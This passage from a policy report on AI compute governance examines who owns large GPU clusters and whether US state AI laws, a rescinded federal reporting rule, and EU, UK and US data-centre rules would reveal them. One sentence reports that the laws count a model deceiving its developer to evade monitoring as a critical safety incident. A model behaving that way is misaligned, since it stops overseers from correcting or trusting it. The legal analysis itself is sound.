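Project members used Alps to visit websites on a large scale, partly to check whether the owners had opted out of AI training. Internet providers outside the centre also noticed the project, and raised alerts because its traffic looked like an attempt to overwhelm websites. The centre runs this public machine well but had not fully anticipated what its users would do with it. Coles and colleagues write that the incident showed the need for explicit policies and active monitoring, and that the centre has since changed its procedures.

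The project also needed help from suppliers. Staff from Nvidia and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which built Alps, co-wrote the engineering paper. With industry partners, the team found a GPU driver fault that made performance unpredictable and an operating system fault that crashed computers. Storage was too slow at first, so the team moved the training data to faster drives. An outside holder attempting its first large run would probably have similar problems, so its suppliers may learn about the run even if no authority does. An experienced firm like High-Flyer might need less help.

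### Aurora and Solstice

The Department of Energy ordered Aurora for its Argonne laboratory in 2019 and opened it to researchers in January 2025. According to the acknowledgments in *Aurora* (2025), the computing centre is one of the department's user facilities, and UChicago Argonne, LLC operates the laboratory under contract. A reporting duty placed only on "the owner" would therefore fall on the department, even though the people who know what is running on the machine work for the contractor.

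Aurora was left out of the table of outside clusters because its size was too uncertain, but *AERIS* (2025), a paper on a weather model trained there, gives enough detail for a better estimate. Aurora has 10,624 nodes with six Intel GPUs each, or 63,744 GPUs. The paper rates each GPU at 458 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Together, the GPUs are about as fast as 29,500 H100s, which would put Aurora between Germany's JUPITER and El Capitan.

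People outside government have trained language models on Aurora. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models called Mula that staff at Intel, which makes Aurora's chips, trained there. One has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion of them for each token, and it learned from 4 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or less than 1% of what Apertus used. The largest Mula model has 220 billion parameters and uses 10 billion of them for each token, but it took less compute, 6 × 10^21 FLOP, because it learned from only 100 billion tokens.

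The Intel team used about 2% of Aurora to train the 7-billion-parameter model. At 40% of its rated speed, the whole machine could do the same computation in 34 minutes. The team later showed that training on nearly 10% of the machine was still about 90% efficient. Users may have run larger jobs without publishing them.

The U.S. Department of Energy announced Solstice in October 2025. Its 100,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, could reach California's threshold in about 12 days. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) describes Solstice as a public-private partnership. Equinox, the smaller companion system, was due in 2026, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and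 partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* reported plans to use the two systems for AI simulation models with three trillion parameters.

There is no sign that anyone has trained a model on Solstice. Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* lists Solstice and Equinox as "in the planning stages". Smith (2026) reports in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* that in July 2026 the laboratory asked companies and universities for ideas on a computing centre of about 100,000 GPUs, with Nvidia as the main partner. The proposed centre is probably Solstice under another name, since the site, supplier and number of chips all match.

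Argonne's request left open who would own the centre and who could use it. Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026) reports that the lab wanted private investors to pay for most of the infrastructure, starting with at least $6 billion in the first 18 months. The lab also asked for advice on governance and user access, and invited organisations to reserve computing time. If investors own the chips and sell some of the computing time, Solstice may resemble a commercial cloud on government land more than a state-owned supercomputer.

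Lux, the new machine at Oak Ridge, already works partly this way. The laboratory operates it, and the chip maker AMD paid part of the cost, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026). Half of its time is set aside for the Genesis Mission. The other half is available to AMD, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026), while TechRadar describes it as up for sale. The AMD announcement lists several projects with time on Lux, including one that will produce AI models for designing materials, but no finished model, which is unsurprising because the machine opened in November 2026. Half of Lux is equivalent to about 5,000 H100s, and the public plans for the Genesis Mission do not cover how AMD or its customers will use their half.

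No AI reporting rule seems to have required the department to declare Aurora or Lux, since the US proposal to make owners report large clusters never took effect. The public knows about these machines because laboratories announce them, enter them in the Top500 and publish research done on them.

### What three cases can show

The table compares each cluster's capacity with a language model whose developers have published its training details. The last column gives the training time calculated from the formula, assuming the whole cluster runs at 40% of its rated speed.

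| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Documented language model | Training FLOP | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire-Flyer 2 | 3,200 | DeepSeek Coder, 33 billion parameters (also used H800s) | 4 × 10^23 | 93 days |
| Alps | 10,752 | Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 6.7 × 10^24 | 27 days |
| Aurora | 29,500 | Mula, 7 billion parameters | 2.4 × 10^22 | 10 days |
| Solstice (planned) | 250,000 | None | None | 28 hours |

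Aurora is the largest of the working clusters, but its documented model took the least computation to train, so cluster size seems to be a poor guide to what an owner has trained. Staff and purpose probably matter more. High-Flyer had engineers experienced in running large training jobs and a founder who wanted to build general AI, and the Swiss universities had a national programme to build a model.

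High-Flyer and the Swiss centre show that an organisation can buy a cluster for one purpose and later train large language models. High-Flyer began its second cluster about two years before it founded DeepSeek, and Alps had been running for about a year when the Apertus campaign began. A duty to report large clusters could have given a regulator that much notice if it had applied in the relevant country and its threshold had been below 3,200 H100-equivalents. A duty triggered by a training run above 10^25 FLOP would not have applied to DeepSeek-V3 or the first Apertus model.

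All three holders were also fairly visible. Anyone could find the owner, location and size of Alps or Aurora, and the Chinese business press covered High-Flyer. But this partly reflects how the cases were chosen, since they are well documented because their holders published papers or became famous. A bank that trained a model for its own trading and never released it would leave no such record.

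For the same reason, the cases cannot show how often outside holders become developers. Estimating that would require a fairly complete list of large clusters and some evidence of what, if anything, each had trained. The public counts provide neither. The chips that Epoch AI could not assign to a named owner would be enough for hundreds of clusters the size of Alps. The cases are consistent with many of those chips' owners training large models, or almost none.

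## What AI laws require developers and cluster owners to report

The public knows about Alps, Aurora and High-Flyer's cluster mostly because their owners chose to publicise them. A law could make other owners report theirs. California and New York now require some developers that train very large AI models to report to the state, but neither state requires owners to report their clusters. In 2024 the US government drafted a rule that would have required companies, universities and individuals to do so, but the threshold was so high that hardly any owner other than a licensed AI developer would have met it.

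### Who counts as a developer in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to frontier developers, meaning persons that have trained or begun to train a frontier model. A frontier model is a foundation model that takes more than 10^26 operations to train. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same tests, according to the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026).

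The foundation model test matters more for outside holders than for AI companies. A trading firm's price model, a carmaker's driving software and a laboratory's weather model each do one job, so they are probably not foundation models however much computation they take. Tesla's Cortex cluster, at an estimated 66,000 H100-equivalents, could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 44 days. If that run produced driving software, Tesla would probably not have to report to either state.

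Both states add the computation used for later changes, such as fine-tuning, to that of the original training run. The rules are less clear for an outside holder that starts from someone else's model. A frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, which suggests that each developer counts only its own. On that reading, a university that used 10^24 FLOP to adapt an open model would have no obligations, even if the original developer had used 10^26. An earlier California bill, which never became law, was more explicit. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would also have become a developer.

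Most duties in both states apply only to large frontier developers, whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. This total includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it. A hedge fund and an AI laboratory with the same controlling owner would therefore add their revenues together. Neither law defines gross revenue, so a trading firm's total could differ greatly depending on whether it counts all proceeds from selling securities or only its gains, and a university might or might not include research grants.

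In practice, the revenue test would exempt few established firms. Finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP within three months takes about 32,500 H100-equivalents. At about $31,000 each, the price implied by Scher and colleagues' 2025 estimate, those chips would cost about $1 billion. A firm that can pay for them from its own business probably has revenue above $500 million. A start-up spending investors' money or a research institute using a public machine may not.

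The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as legislators originally passed it, defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that a 2026 amendment replaced this test with California's revenue figure. A developer with more revenue can now have many more duties than one that spent the same amount on training.

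### Models that stay in-house

The table compares the main duties of smaller and large frontier developers. Unless it names one state, the entry applies to both.

| Duty | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report when releasing a model | Yes | Yes, with a summary of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | The same |
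| Publish a safety framework | No | Yes, with a yearly review |
| Send the state summaries of risks from in-house use | No | Normally every three months |
| Register with the state | No | New York only |
| Civil penalty for breaking these duties | None | Up to $1 million per violation; up to $3 million for repeats in New York |

An owner that keeps its model in-house doesn't have to publish the release report, because both states define deploying a model as making it available to a third party. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment.

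A large developer would still have to produce the other documents. If the trading firm had revenue above $500 million and trained a general language model for its own analysts, it would have to publish a safety framework that covers in-house use and send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. A firm becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, so a state could learn of a private project before the model was finished. However, SB 53 sets no deadline for a developer's first framework, and the firm could redact trade secrets from the published version.

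A smaller developer with an in-house model has to report almost nothing except critical safety incidents. These include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which both laws define as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases such a risk. Neither law's reporting provisions impose a civil penalty on a smaller developer that fails to report an incident.

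State AI laws may apply even when a developer's cluster is in another state. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A Manhattan trading firm with its chips in Texas would probably fall under the law if its staff used the model in Manhattan. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, notes that SB 53 does not explicitly restrict its scope to developers in California, although the state might struggle to enforce it against a company with no business there.

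### Whether public bodies are covered

New York's definition of a person lists individuals, partnerships, companies and similar bodies, and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". The law therefore does not cover government agencies, but it may cover a company that runs a government laboratory. UChicago Argonne, LLC, which operates the site of the Aurora supercomputer for the Department of Energy, is a limited liability company, one of the forms on New York's list. The law would apply to it only if it trained a frontier model with some connection to New York.

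SB 53 also applies to a "person" but does not define the word. A year earlier, SB 1047 used the same nongovernmental definition as New York. California's legislators might have left that definition out of SB 53 to include public bodies, or the omission might just be a drafting choice.

*Stone v. Alameda Health System*, a California Supreme Court ruling (Corrigan, 2024), offers some guidance. Two hospital workers had sued Alameda Health System, a public hospital authority, over missed meal and rest breaks. The court unanimously held that the legislature had not meant the rules on breaks to bind public employers. The opinion describes a traditional principle that general words in a statute do not cover government agencies unless the legislature says so. An exception allows general words to cover an agency if this would not interfere with the state's sovereign powers. Both the principle and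 the exception are only aids to interpretation, and evidence of what the legislature intended can override them.

These principles support conflicting readings of SB 53. The legislature's findings are mostly about companies, and a gross revenue test suits a business better than an agency. But requiring the University of California to report an accident with an AI model seems unlikely to interfere with the state's sovereign powers. The law probably does not cover state agencies, but whether it covers public universities seems uncertain. Private universities cannot argue that they are excluded as public bodies, and SB 53 has no academic exemption.

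SB 53 may make little difference to federal laboratories in California, such as Lawrence Livermore, which runs El Capitan. Most of the law's duties concern catastrophic risk, and its definition of that risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

### New York's exemption for universities and Empire AI

New York's AI law exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent such colleges and universities are engaging in academic research" on AI models (New York State Senate, *Exceptions*, 2026). It also exempts Empire AI, a shared public computing project, whether or not its work is academic.

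The university exemption is fairly narrow. It covers only institutions in New York, so Texas A&M could not rely on it if it released a frontier model in the state. The 2025 version did not have this limit. The phrase "to the extent" means that a university can be exempt for one project and not for another. A study of how language models learn would presumably qualify, but a general model that a university trained to sell to hospitals probably would not. A start-up founded by the university's professors would not qualify because it is not a university. The law does not define academic research, so it is unclear whether projects with industrial partners qualify.

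A university might also train a frontier model as research and then hand it to a company. The 2025 version would have placed a large developer's duties on anyone who received full intellectual property rights to a model from a seller who kept none. The final law has no such rule. A company that acquired the university's model would not have trained it, so the company might not count as a frontier developer unless it did enough further training of its own. The state could then receive no report from either the university or the company.

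Empire AI consists of two organisations, a consortium and a research institute. The New York State Senate's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024) describes the consortium as a not-for-profit corporation created to build and manage the institute, which is a state-owned research and computing facility at the University at Buffalo. The RAISE Act's exemption covers these organisations but not everyone who uses their machine. A professor using it would have to rely on the university exemption, and a company using it would have no exemption. The consortium itself could train a frontier model for any purpose without reporting under the Act. The state may still find out, since it owns the facility and can presumably ask what is running there, but the office that enforces the Act would have no right to a report.

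For now, the exemptions make little difference, because even a university with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need most of a year to train a frontier model. The exemptions would matter much more if New York lowered its threshold, or copied them into a law on owning clusters.

### What the filings leave out

A developer can comply fully with both state laws without describing its clusters. The safety framework California requires covers ten topics, including risk assessment, outside evaluators and the security of unreleased models. The release report covers details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. Neither document has to include the number of chips, their location or the amount of computation used in training.

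New York's registration form is closer to a record of ownership. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer must give its business names, its main address, its offices in New York and three contacts. A privately held developer must also list everyone with a stake of at least 5%. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes hands. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed. For a secretive trading firm, appearing on that list would be a significant disclosure that it had trained or started to train a frontier model, though the state would still not know where the firm's chips were.

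New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The state can act against companies that do not register, but a spokeswoman did not explain how. The fine is $1,000 a day plus the developer's unpaid share of the regulator's costs. This is small compared with the price of a cluster that could train a frontier model. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

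New York and California could later require more reporting. Morrison Foerster writes that New York's new office has broad rulemaking powers and may add reporting requirements. The office could perhaps use these powers to ask registered developers about their clusters, but it would have a harder time justifying questions to an owner that had never trained a frontier model. In California, the Department of Technology must review the law's definitions each year from 2027. It must consider whether someone other than the developer could verify who is covered, which is very difficult now because coverage depends on the size of a private training run.

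SB 53 also sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would ideally be part of the University of California. The consortium's report, due by 1 January 2027, must analyse the state's existing public, private and non-profit cloud computing infrastructure. This part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The analysis would resemble an inventory, but a trading firm's private cluster might not count as cloud infrastructure, and the consortium has no stated power to make owners answer its questions.

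The European Union's stricter duties and China's veto over AI products leave the same gap, because owning a cluster triggers neither.

### The US plan to make owners report clusters

Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing powerful general-purpose models, and separately from any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. A cluster report had to disclose the cluster's existence, location and computing power. The government would also have learned who held the cluster, because the holder had to file the report, but not what an owner without a large model used it for.

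The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that support national defence. On 26 January 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, such models. BIS had to identify a company before surveying it, so the survey could not uncover unknown owners. The rule that BIS proposed that September would have required owners to report without being contacted first.

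The proposal defined a "covered U.S. person" as any citizen, permanent resident, organisation formed under US law (including its foreign branches), or person located in the United States. BIS's definition of a company included academic institutions and research centres, so the rule would not have been limited to businesses. The proposal does not mention federal agencies, but a contractor that runs a government laboratory would probably have counted as an organisation formed under US law.

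Under BIS's plan, an owner intending to acquire a large cluster within six months would have had to email BIS by the next quarterly deadline. BIS would then have sent questions, and the owner would have had 30 days to answer them, with shorter deadlines for corrections and clarifications. In each of the next seven quarters, an owner with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this, so a single purchase could have led to about two years of filings.

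In AGORA's copy of the draft, organizations would have had to confirm that they had nothing to report only after filing a first notification. If an organization had never filed, BIS would not have known whether it had no cluster or was hiding one.

The draft rule was also unclear about clusters that already existed. The executive order covered anyone who possessed a large cluster, but the draft rule covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of one. BIS's explanation of the rule refers to companies that "have developed" clusters, so BIS probably meant to include existing ones. An owner who had finished building before the rule took effect could still have argued that it had nothing to report.

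Another problem was that the draft rule required BIS to ask only about models. The four required topics were training activities, control of the finished model, safety tests, and other information about the model's safety or national security. The executive order required BIS to collect information about a cluster's location and speed, and BIS could have added questions about both, but the draft rule did not require it to.

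### How large a cluster had to be

An owner would have had to report a cluster only if its theoretical maximum speed was above 10^20 operations per second. BIS excluded sparsity, a technique in which chips skip zeros, so that manufacturers' higher advertised speeds would not count. At the H100's 16-bit speed, the threshold works out as follows:

10^20 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 H100s

An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so about 50,500 would reach the threshold at 8-bit precision. The draft refers only to integer or floating-point operations "for AI training" without specifying a precision, and developers train models with both 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. An owner of 70,000 H100s could have argued that its cluster was below the threshold, and BIS that it was well above.

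The cluster threshold is consistent with the one for models. At 40% of its maximum speed, a cluster of 101,000 H100s would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold for a training run. An owner with half as many chips could do the same in 58 days. If the cluster's speed was measured at 16-bit precision, that owner would have had to report only the training run, not the cluster. The training-run requirement was broader than the state laws because it applied to any AI model, not just foundation models. Tesla, for example, would have had to report a sufficiently large run even if it was training driving software.

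The machines also had to be connected by a data-centre network faster than 300 gigabits per second. They could be connected "transitively", so if machine A had a fast link to B, and B had one to C, all three belonged to the same cluster. Two halls of 60,000 H100s each, joined by a slower link, would have counted as two clusters, both below the 16-bit threshold. A cluster built entirely with 200-gigabit connections would not have counted at any size unless BIS added up each machine's connections, which the draft does not address. SB 1047 set the same computing-speed threshold but required only 100 gigabits per second. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill would have made cluster operators check who their customers were, so it would have done little about an owner with no customers.

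The next table applies the proposed threshold to the largest US outside clusters with known or planned sizes. It assumes that each cluster had a fast enough network and that the rule applied to its holder.

| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Share of 16-bit threshold | Reportable at 16 bits? | Reportable at 8 bits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas A&M (planned) | 760 | 0.8% | No | No |
| Lux | 10,000 | 10% | No | No |
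| Frontier | 15,000 | 15% | No | No |
| Aurora | 29,500 | 29% | No | No |
| El Capitan | 44,000 | 44% | No | No |
| Cortex, Tesla | 66,000 | 65% | No | Yes |
| Solstice (planned) | 250,000 | 250% | Yes | Yes |

None of the working clusters would have exceeded the threshold measured at 16-bit precision, and only Tesla's would have at 8-bit. The trading firm with 10,000 H100s would have needed ten times as many to reach it at 16-bit. Alps, JUPITER and Eni's machines are below the threshold even at 8-bit, and they are in Europe. Although the rule covered possession in principle, it would therefore have revealed almost nothing about the outside holders missing from public counts.

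BIS did not expect to find them. It estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and described them all as "well-resourced technology companies". Faster and cheaper chips would have brought more owners up to a fixed threshold, but BIS planned to update the threshold and noted that this could limit the number of additional reports.

Universities might have had more to report under a separate survey that BIS planned for biological models. The executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences. Even Texas A&M's 760 chips could perform that many operations in about four days. The survey could have covered many more universities, but BIS would have learned about their clusters only indirectly, through reports on the models.

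The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment on the proposal. BIS asked whether quarterly reporting was appropriate, how it should store such sensitive information, and whether the thresholds were right. President Trump rescinded the executive order on 20 January 2025, and AGORA lists the rule as proposed but not finalised. The rescission removed the instruction to write the rule, but not necessarily every legal basis for a similar one, because the draft also relied on the Defense Production Act and an older executive order.

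### Whether research should be exempt

One argument for research exemptions is cost. A university has less money for compliance than a large AI company, and New York charges large frontier developers to cover the cost of administering its law. But BIS's estimate of the federal reporting burden was modest. It expected its survey to take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if divided among 15 companies. That is two months of one person's work, and the survey includes detailed questions about models. Reporting only a cluster's size and location should take much less time.

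Academic freedom is a better reason to exempt researchers from some duties. A researcher who has to publish a risk assessment before releasing a model may choose a safer topic or release less. This concern was stronger under the 2025 version of New York's law, which would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law has no such prohibition. Telling the state that a university owns 10,000 chips would not restrict what its researchers study, but follow-up questions from a regulator about individual projects might.

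Universities also campaigned against New York's bill even though it exempted their academic research. Field (2025) reported in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* that technology companies and academic institutions spent roughly $17,000 to $25,000 on advertisements against the bill. An opinion article in amNewYork, *AI Research and Investment Face Regulatory Headwinds if RAISE Act Becomes Law*, called the bill well-intentioned but misguided and stressed the state's investment in Empire AI. Some universities may have worried about their industrial partners, which the exemption would not protect. If so, a wider exemption for academic research might not have satisfied them.

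Supporters can also argue that academic research poses little risk. University clusters are usually small and shared by many people, and researchers tend to publish their work, so a secret project is less likely. But a model can do the same harm whether a university or a company trained it, and researchers who publish a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) cannot take them back. Both state laws define catastrophic risk by the harm a model could help cause, regardless of who owns the model. An exemption based on the owner also gives a company a reason to move its training to a university partner, although New York limits its exemption to academic research, which should prevent the most obvious abuses.

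California avoids most of this problem by setting a high threshold and giving smaller developers fewer duties. Its legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that those companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation might then be needed. If California lowered its threshold to 10^24 FLOP, the law would cover a project like Apertus, and a university might have a reasonable case for simpler duties.

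The case for exempting universities from reporting their clusters is much weaker than the case for exempting them from safety frameworks. Reporting is a small burden, the report need not describe anyone's research, and a regulator can't judge whether a cluster poses little risk without knowing its size. New York could keep its exemption from safety frameworks and still ask each university, and Empire AI, for a yearly count of its chips.

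## What energy, security and planning rules reveal about data centres

Several governments collect information from data centre operators, mainly to save electricity and water or to prevent outages. These rules apply to data centres above a certain power capacity, whatever the computers are for, so they can cover a university or trading firm that has never trained a frontier model. The European Union's reporting scheme is in force and includes fairly small sites. A British bill is close to becoming law, and proposals in the United States and Malaysia are less advanced.

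The thresholds are in kilowatts or megawatts, so comparing them with a cluster requires converting its chip count to power. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the computers at a site with 10,000 H100s use nearly 13 of the roughly 14 megawatts the site needs. Some thresholds apply only to the computers' share, called the IT load, and others apply to the whole site.

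### Energy reporting in the European Union

Under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, a data centre must report every year if its installed computers have a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. About 400 H100s would reach that threshold. Operators report to a European database or a national platform by 15 May for the previous calendar year, according to EUDCA, a trade association for data centres. The duty applies whether or not the data centre has customers. JUPITER in Germany and Eni's HPC7 in Italy are far above the threshold, while Alps is outside the scheme because it is in Switzerland, which is not in the EU.

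A data centre's report lists its owner, operator, municipality, installed IT power, and yearly energy and water use. It also covers computing equipment and data traffic, but not the number of AI chips. For a university with its own data centre building, the report is enough to establish that a large computing site exists, roughly where it is and who runs it.

The reports are less useful when a firm rents space in a colocation data centre, where customers install their own machines but the building's operator files the report. If a trading firm kept 1,000 chips there, they would be included in the operator's total, and the firm would not be named.

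About 770 sites reported in the first round, which covered 2023. That was 36% of an estimated total of more than 2,000, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. Participation may have improved since, but a regulator could not have concluded that a site did not exist just because it had not reported. Electricity records might help to find such sites.

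The public sees much less than the authorities do, because the Commission publishes national and EU-wide totals. After the Commission raised concerns about commercial confidentiality, Papaevangelou requested access only to anonymised figures for each site. A national AI regulator would presumably need its own legal right to see the individual reports.

The directive exempts data centres used for defence and civil protection. A defence ministry would therefore not have to report a cluster of 10,000 H100s, although a civilian agency that ran forecasts on the same cluster would.

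### Security rules in the United Kingdom

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require operators of large data centres to protect them against attacks and failures, and to report serious incidents. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025), the rules would apply from a rated IT load of 1 megawatt, or about 800 H100s. The threshold would be 10 megawatts, or about 8,000 H100s, for data centres run on an "enterprise basis", meaning that their sole purpose is to provide IT services for their owner's own operations.

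Most outside holders run computers for their own use, so they would usually face the higher threshold of 10 megawatts. Whether the trading firm's 10,000 H100s exceed it depends on how the regulator measures rated IT load. The explanatory notes define rated IT load as the maximum power available to the computers, which would put the firm above the threshold at 13 megawatts. The UK government's *Data centres*, a factsheet updated in March 2026, describes it as the power supplied in normal operation. Servers often draw less than their maximum, so by that definition the firm might be just below the threshold.

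With newer chips, the firm would be clearly below the threshold. Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts and its newer Blackwell chip, the B200, at 1,000 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. Since a Blackwell chip has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, it provides about 75% more computing power per watt, and the firm could match its 10,000 H100s with about 7 megawatts of Blackwell servers. According to the factsheet, the government will be able to adjust the scope as technology changes. It would have to do so fairly often to keep covering clusters of the same computing power.

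#### What the regulator would receive

Operators above the thresholds would have three months to register with Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, and would have to give their name, address, contact details and directors' names. According to the parliamentary debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13*, the duty is there because the government has limited information about the data centre sector. Operators of other essential services have no equivalent duty.

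The registration details describe the operator more than the site. They do not include a chip count or, it seems, the data centre's exact capacity. Ministers could add categories through secondary legislation, and Ofcom could request further information, interview staff and enter premises. These powers would be for checking security, so Ofcom might struggle to justify asking a trading firm what models it trains. However, the bill would let regulators share information with other relevant public bodies, so an AI regulator might at least get the list of operators.

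#### Crown and university sites

The bill covers data centres run by or for the Crown, which includes government departments. It exempts services provided by the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, and commercial services that handle government data classified as secret or top secret. A civilian agency with a large enough cluster would therefore have to register.

Neither the notes on the data centre clauses nor the factsheet mentions universities, so a university would have to apply the ordinary tests. The threshold would be 10 megawatts for a machine room that served only the university, but 1 megawatt if the university also rented out space or ran computers for local companies. Shared research machines are harder to classify, because a university could argue that giving computing time to researchers elsewhere is part of its own academic work, and Ofcom could reasonably disagree.

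A university would not come under the rules just for being a research organisation. The law firm Burges Salmon lists research among the sectors that the EU's equivalent cybersecurity law includes and the UK leaves out. A small university data centre could still come under the bill as a critical supplier. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan said that this route would partly cover smaller data centres that essential services rely on. A university that ran important systems for a hospital might qualify, but because of those systems rather than its AI cluster.

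The bill is not yet law. The House of Commons considered amendments from the House of Lords on 24 November 2026, and the Lords are due to consider the bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after it passes, the data centre duties will begin only when ministers make secondary legislation.

#### Planning and licensing

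The UK also offers faster grid connections to data centres that it considers strategic. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) describes the Data Centre Covenant, a policy published in October that requires these sites to meet five tests. The security test includes sharing information with the government. The government has not settled what counts as strategic. A university with an existing power supply would have little reason to apply, and a secretive firm might prefer to wait longer for its connection.

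Singapore's parliament passed a law in October 2026 that requires a licence for any data centre with an IT load of at least 3 megawatts, or about 2,400 H100s, according to CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability*. This licence concerns energy efficiency and appears to cover companies that run data centres for their own use. A separate security licence applies only to colocation and cloud data centres of 10 megawatts or more.

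### Proposed and existing rules in the United States

Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (S.5054; U.S. Senate, 2026) in July 2026. The bill would require operators of data centres with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more to report every year to the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency, or to their state if it chose to collect the reports. The threshold would apply whether or not a site does any AI work. Twenty-five megawatts is enough to run about 18,000 H100s with overheads. The trading firm's 14-megawatt site would be too small to be covered.

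Operators would report their monthly electricity use, peak demand, on-site generation, long-term power contracts, backup generators and water sources. New sites would have to file estimates at least 180 days before opening, so the authorities would know about a large data centre before its computers were running. The two federal agencies would publish the reports on their websites. The reports would not cover the number or type of chips, or the tenants who own them.

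The bill does define an "AI data center", but only for tax purposes. Owners of such sites would lose an accelerated tax deduction unless the building met a green standard. A site would qualify if it had at least one GPU and used at least 20% of its space or capacity for AI. The bill does not specify whether to measure space or capacity, and the law firm King & Spalding points out in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) that the bill gives no method for calculating the percentage. The trading firm would have to work out its share before claiming the deduction. Universities and public bodies generally pay no income tax on their main activities, so most would have no reason to do the calculation.

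S.5054 would give authorities stronger means of checking reports than the EU scheme appears to. They could ask electricity and water utilities for the same information that an operator must disclose, and the bill would override confidentiality agreements that prevented this. An operator that knowingly failed to report could be fined up to $100,000 a day. Fines at that rate would become serious within a few months for a firm spending hundreds of millions of dollars on chips.

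Data centres that operate exclusively for the federal government, probably including those at most national laboratories, would be exempt. The White House budget office would set standards for agencies to compile similar information and send it to congressional committees, with exceptions for national security. Congress might therefore know more about these sites than the public does.

A mixed site such as Argonne's planned Solstice would be harder to classify. Its 100,000 Blackwell chips alone would draw about 100 megawatts. If private investors sold part of its computing time, it would count as a "dual-use" data centre, and the budget office would decide how much the operator had to report.

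King & Spalding thought in July that the bill was unlikely to pass in its existing form before the session ended. If Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The U.S. Senate's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), a separate bill introduced in March, faces the same deadline.

Existing federal surveys do not produce a list of data centre sites. The Energy Information Administration's periodic survey of commercial buildings includes questions about data centres and servers, but it covers only a sample of buildings and keeps respondents' identities confidential. It can still improve estimates of national electricity use.

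State rules on large electricity users mostly concern much bigger sites. Texas's Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, generally applies to new connections of at least 75 megawatts, enough to run about 54,000 H100s. Applicants must disclose whether they are seeking a similar connection elsewhere in the state, which helps grid planners discount duplicate requests. Virginia's General Assembly has instead taxed data centres' electricity, with the first collection set for September 2026. Collecting the tax requires identifying which electricity customers are data centres. This could produce a useful list, but it would not show which data centres have AI chips.

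### Malaysia's plan to count chips

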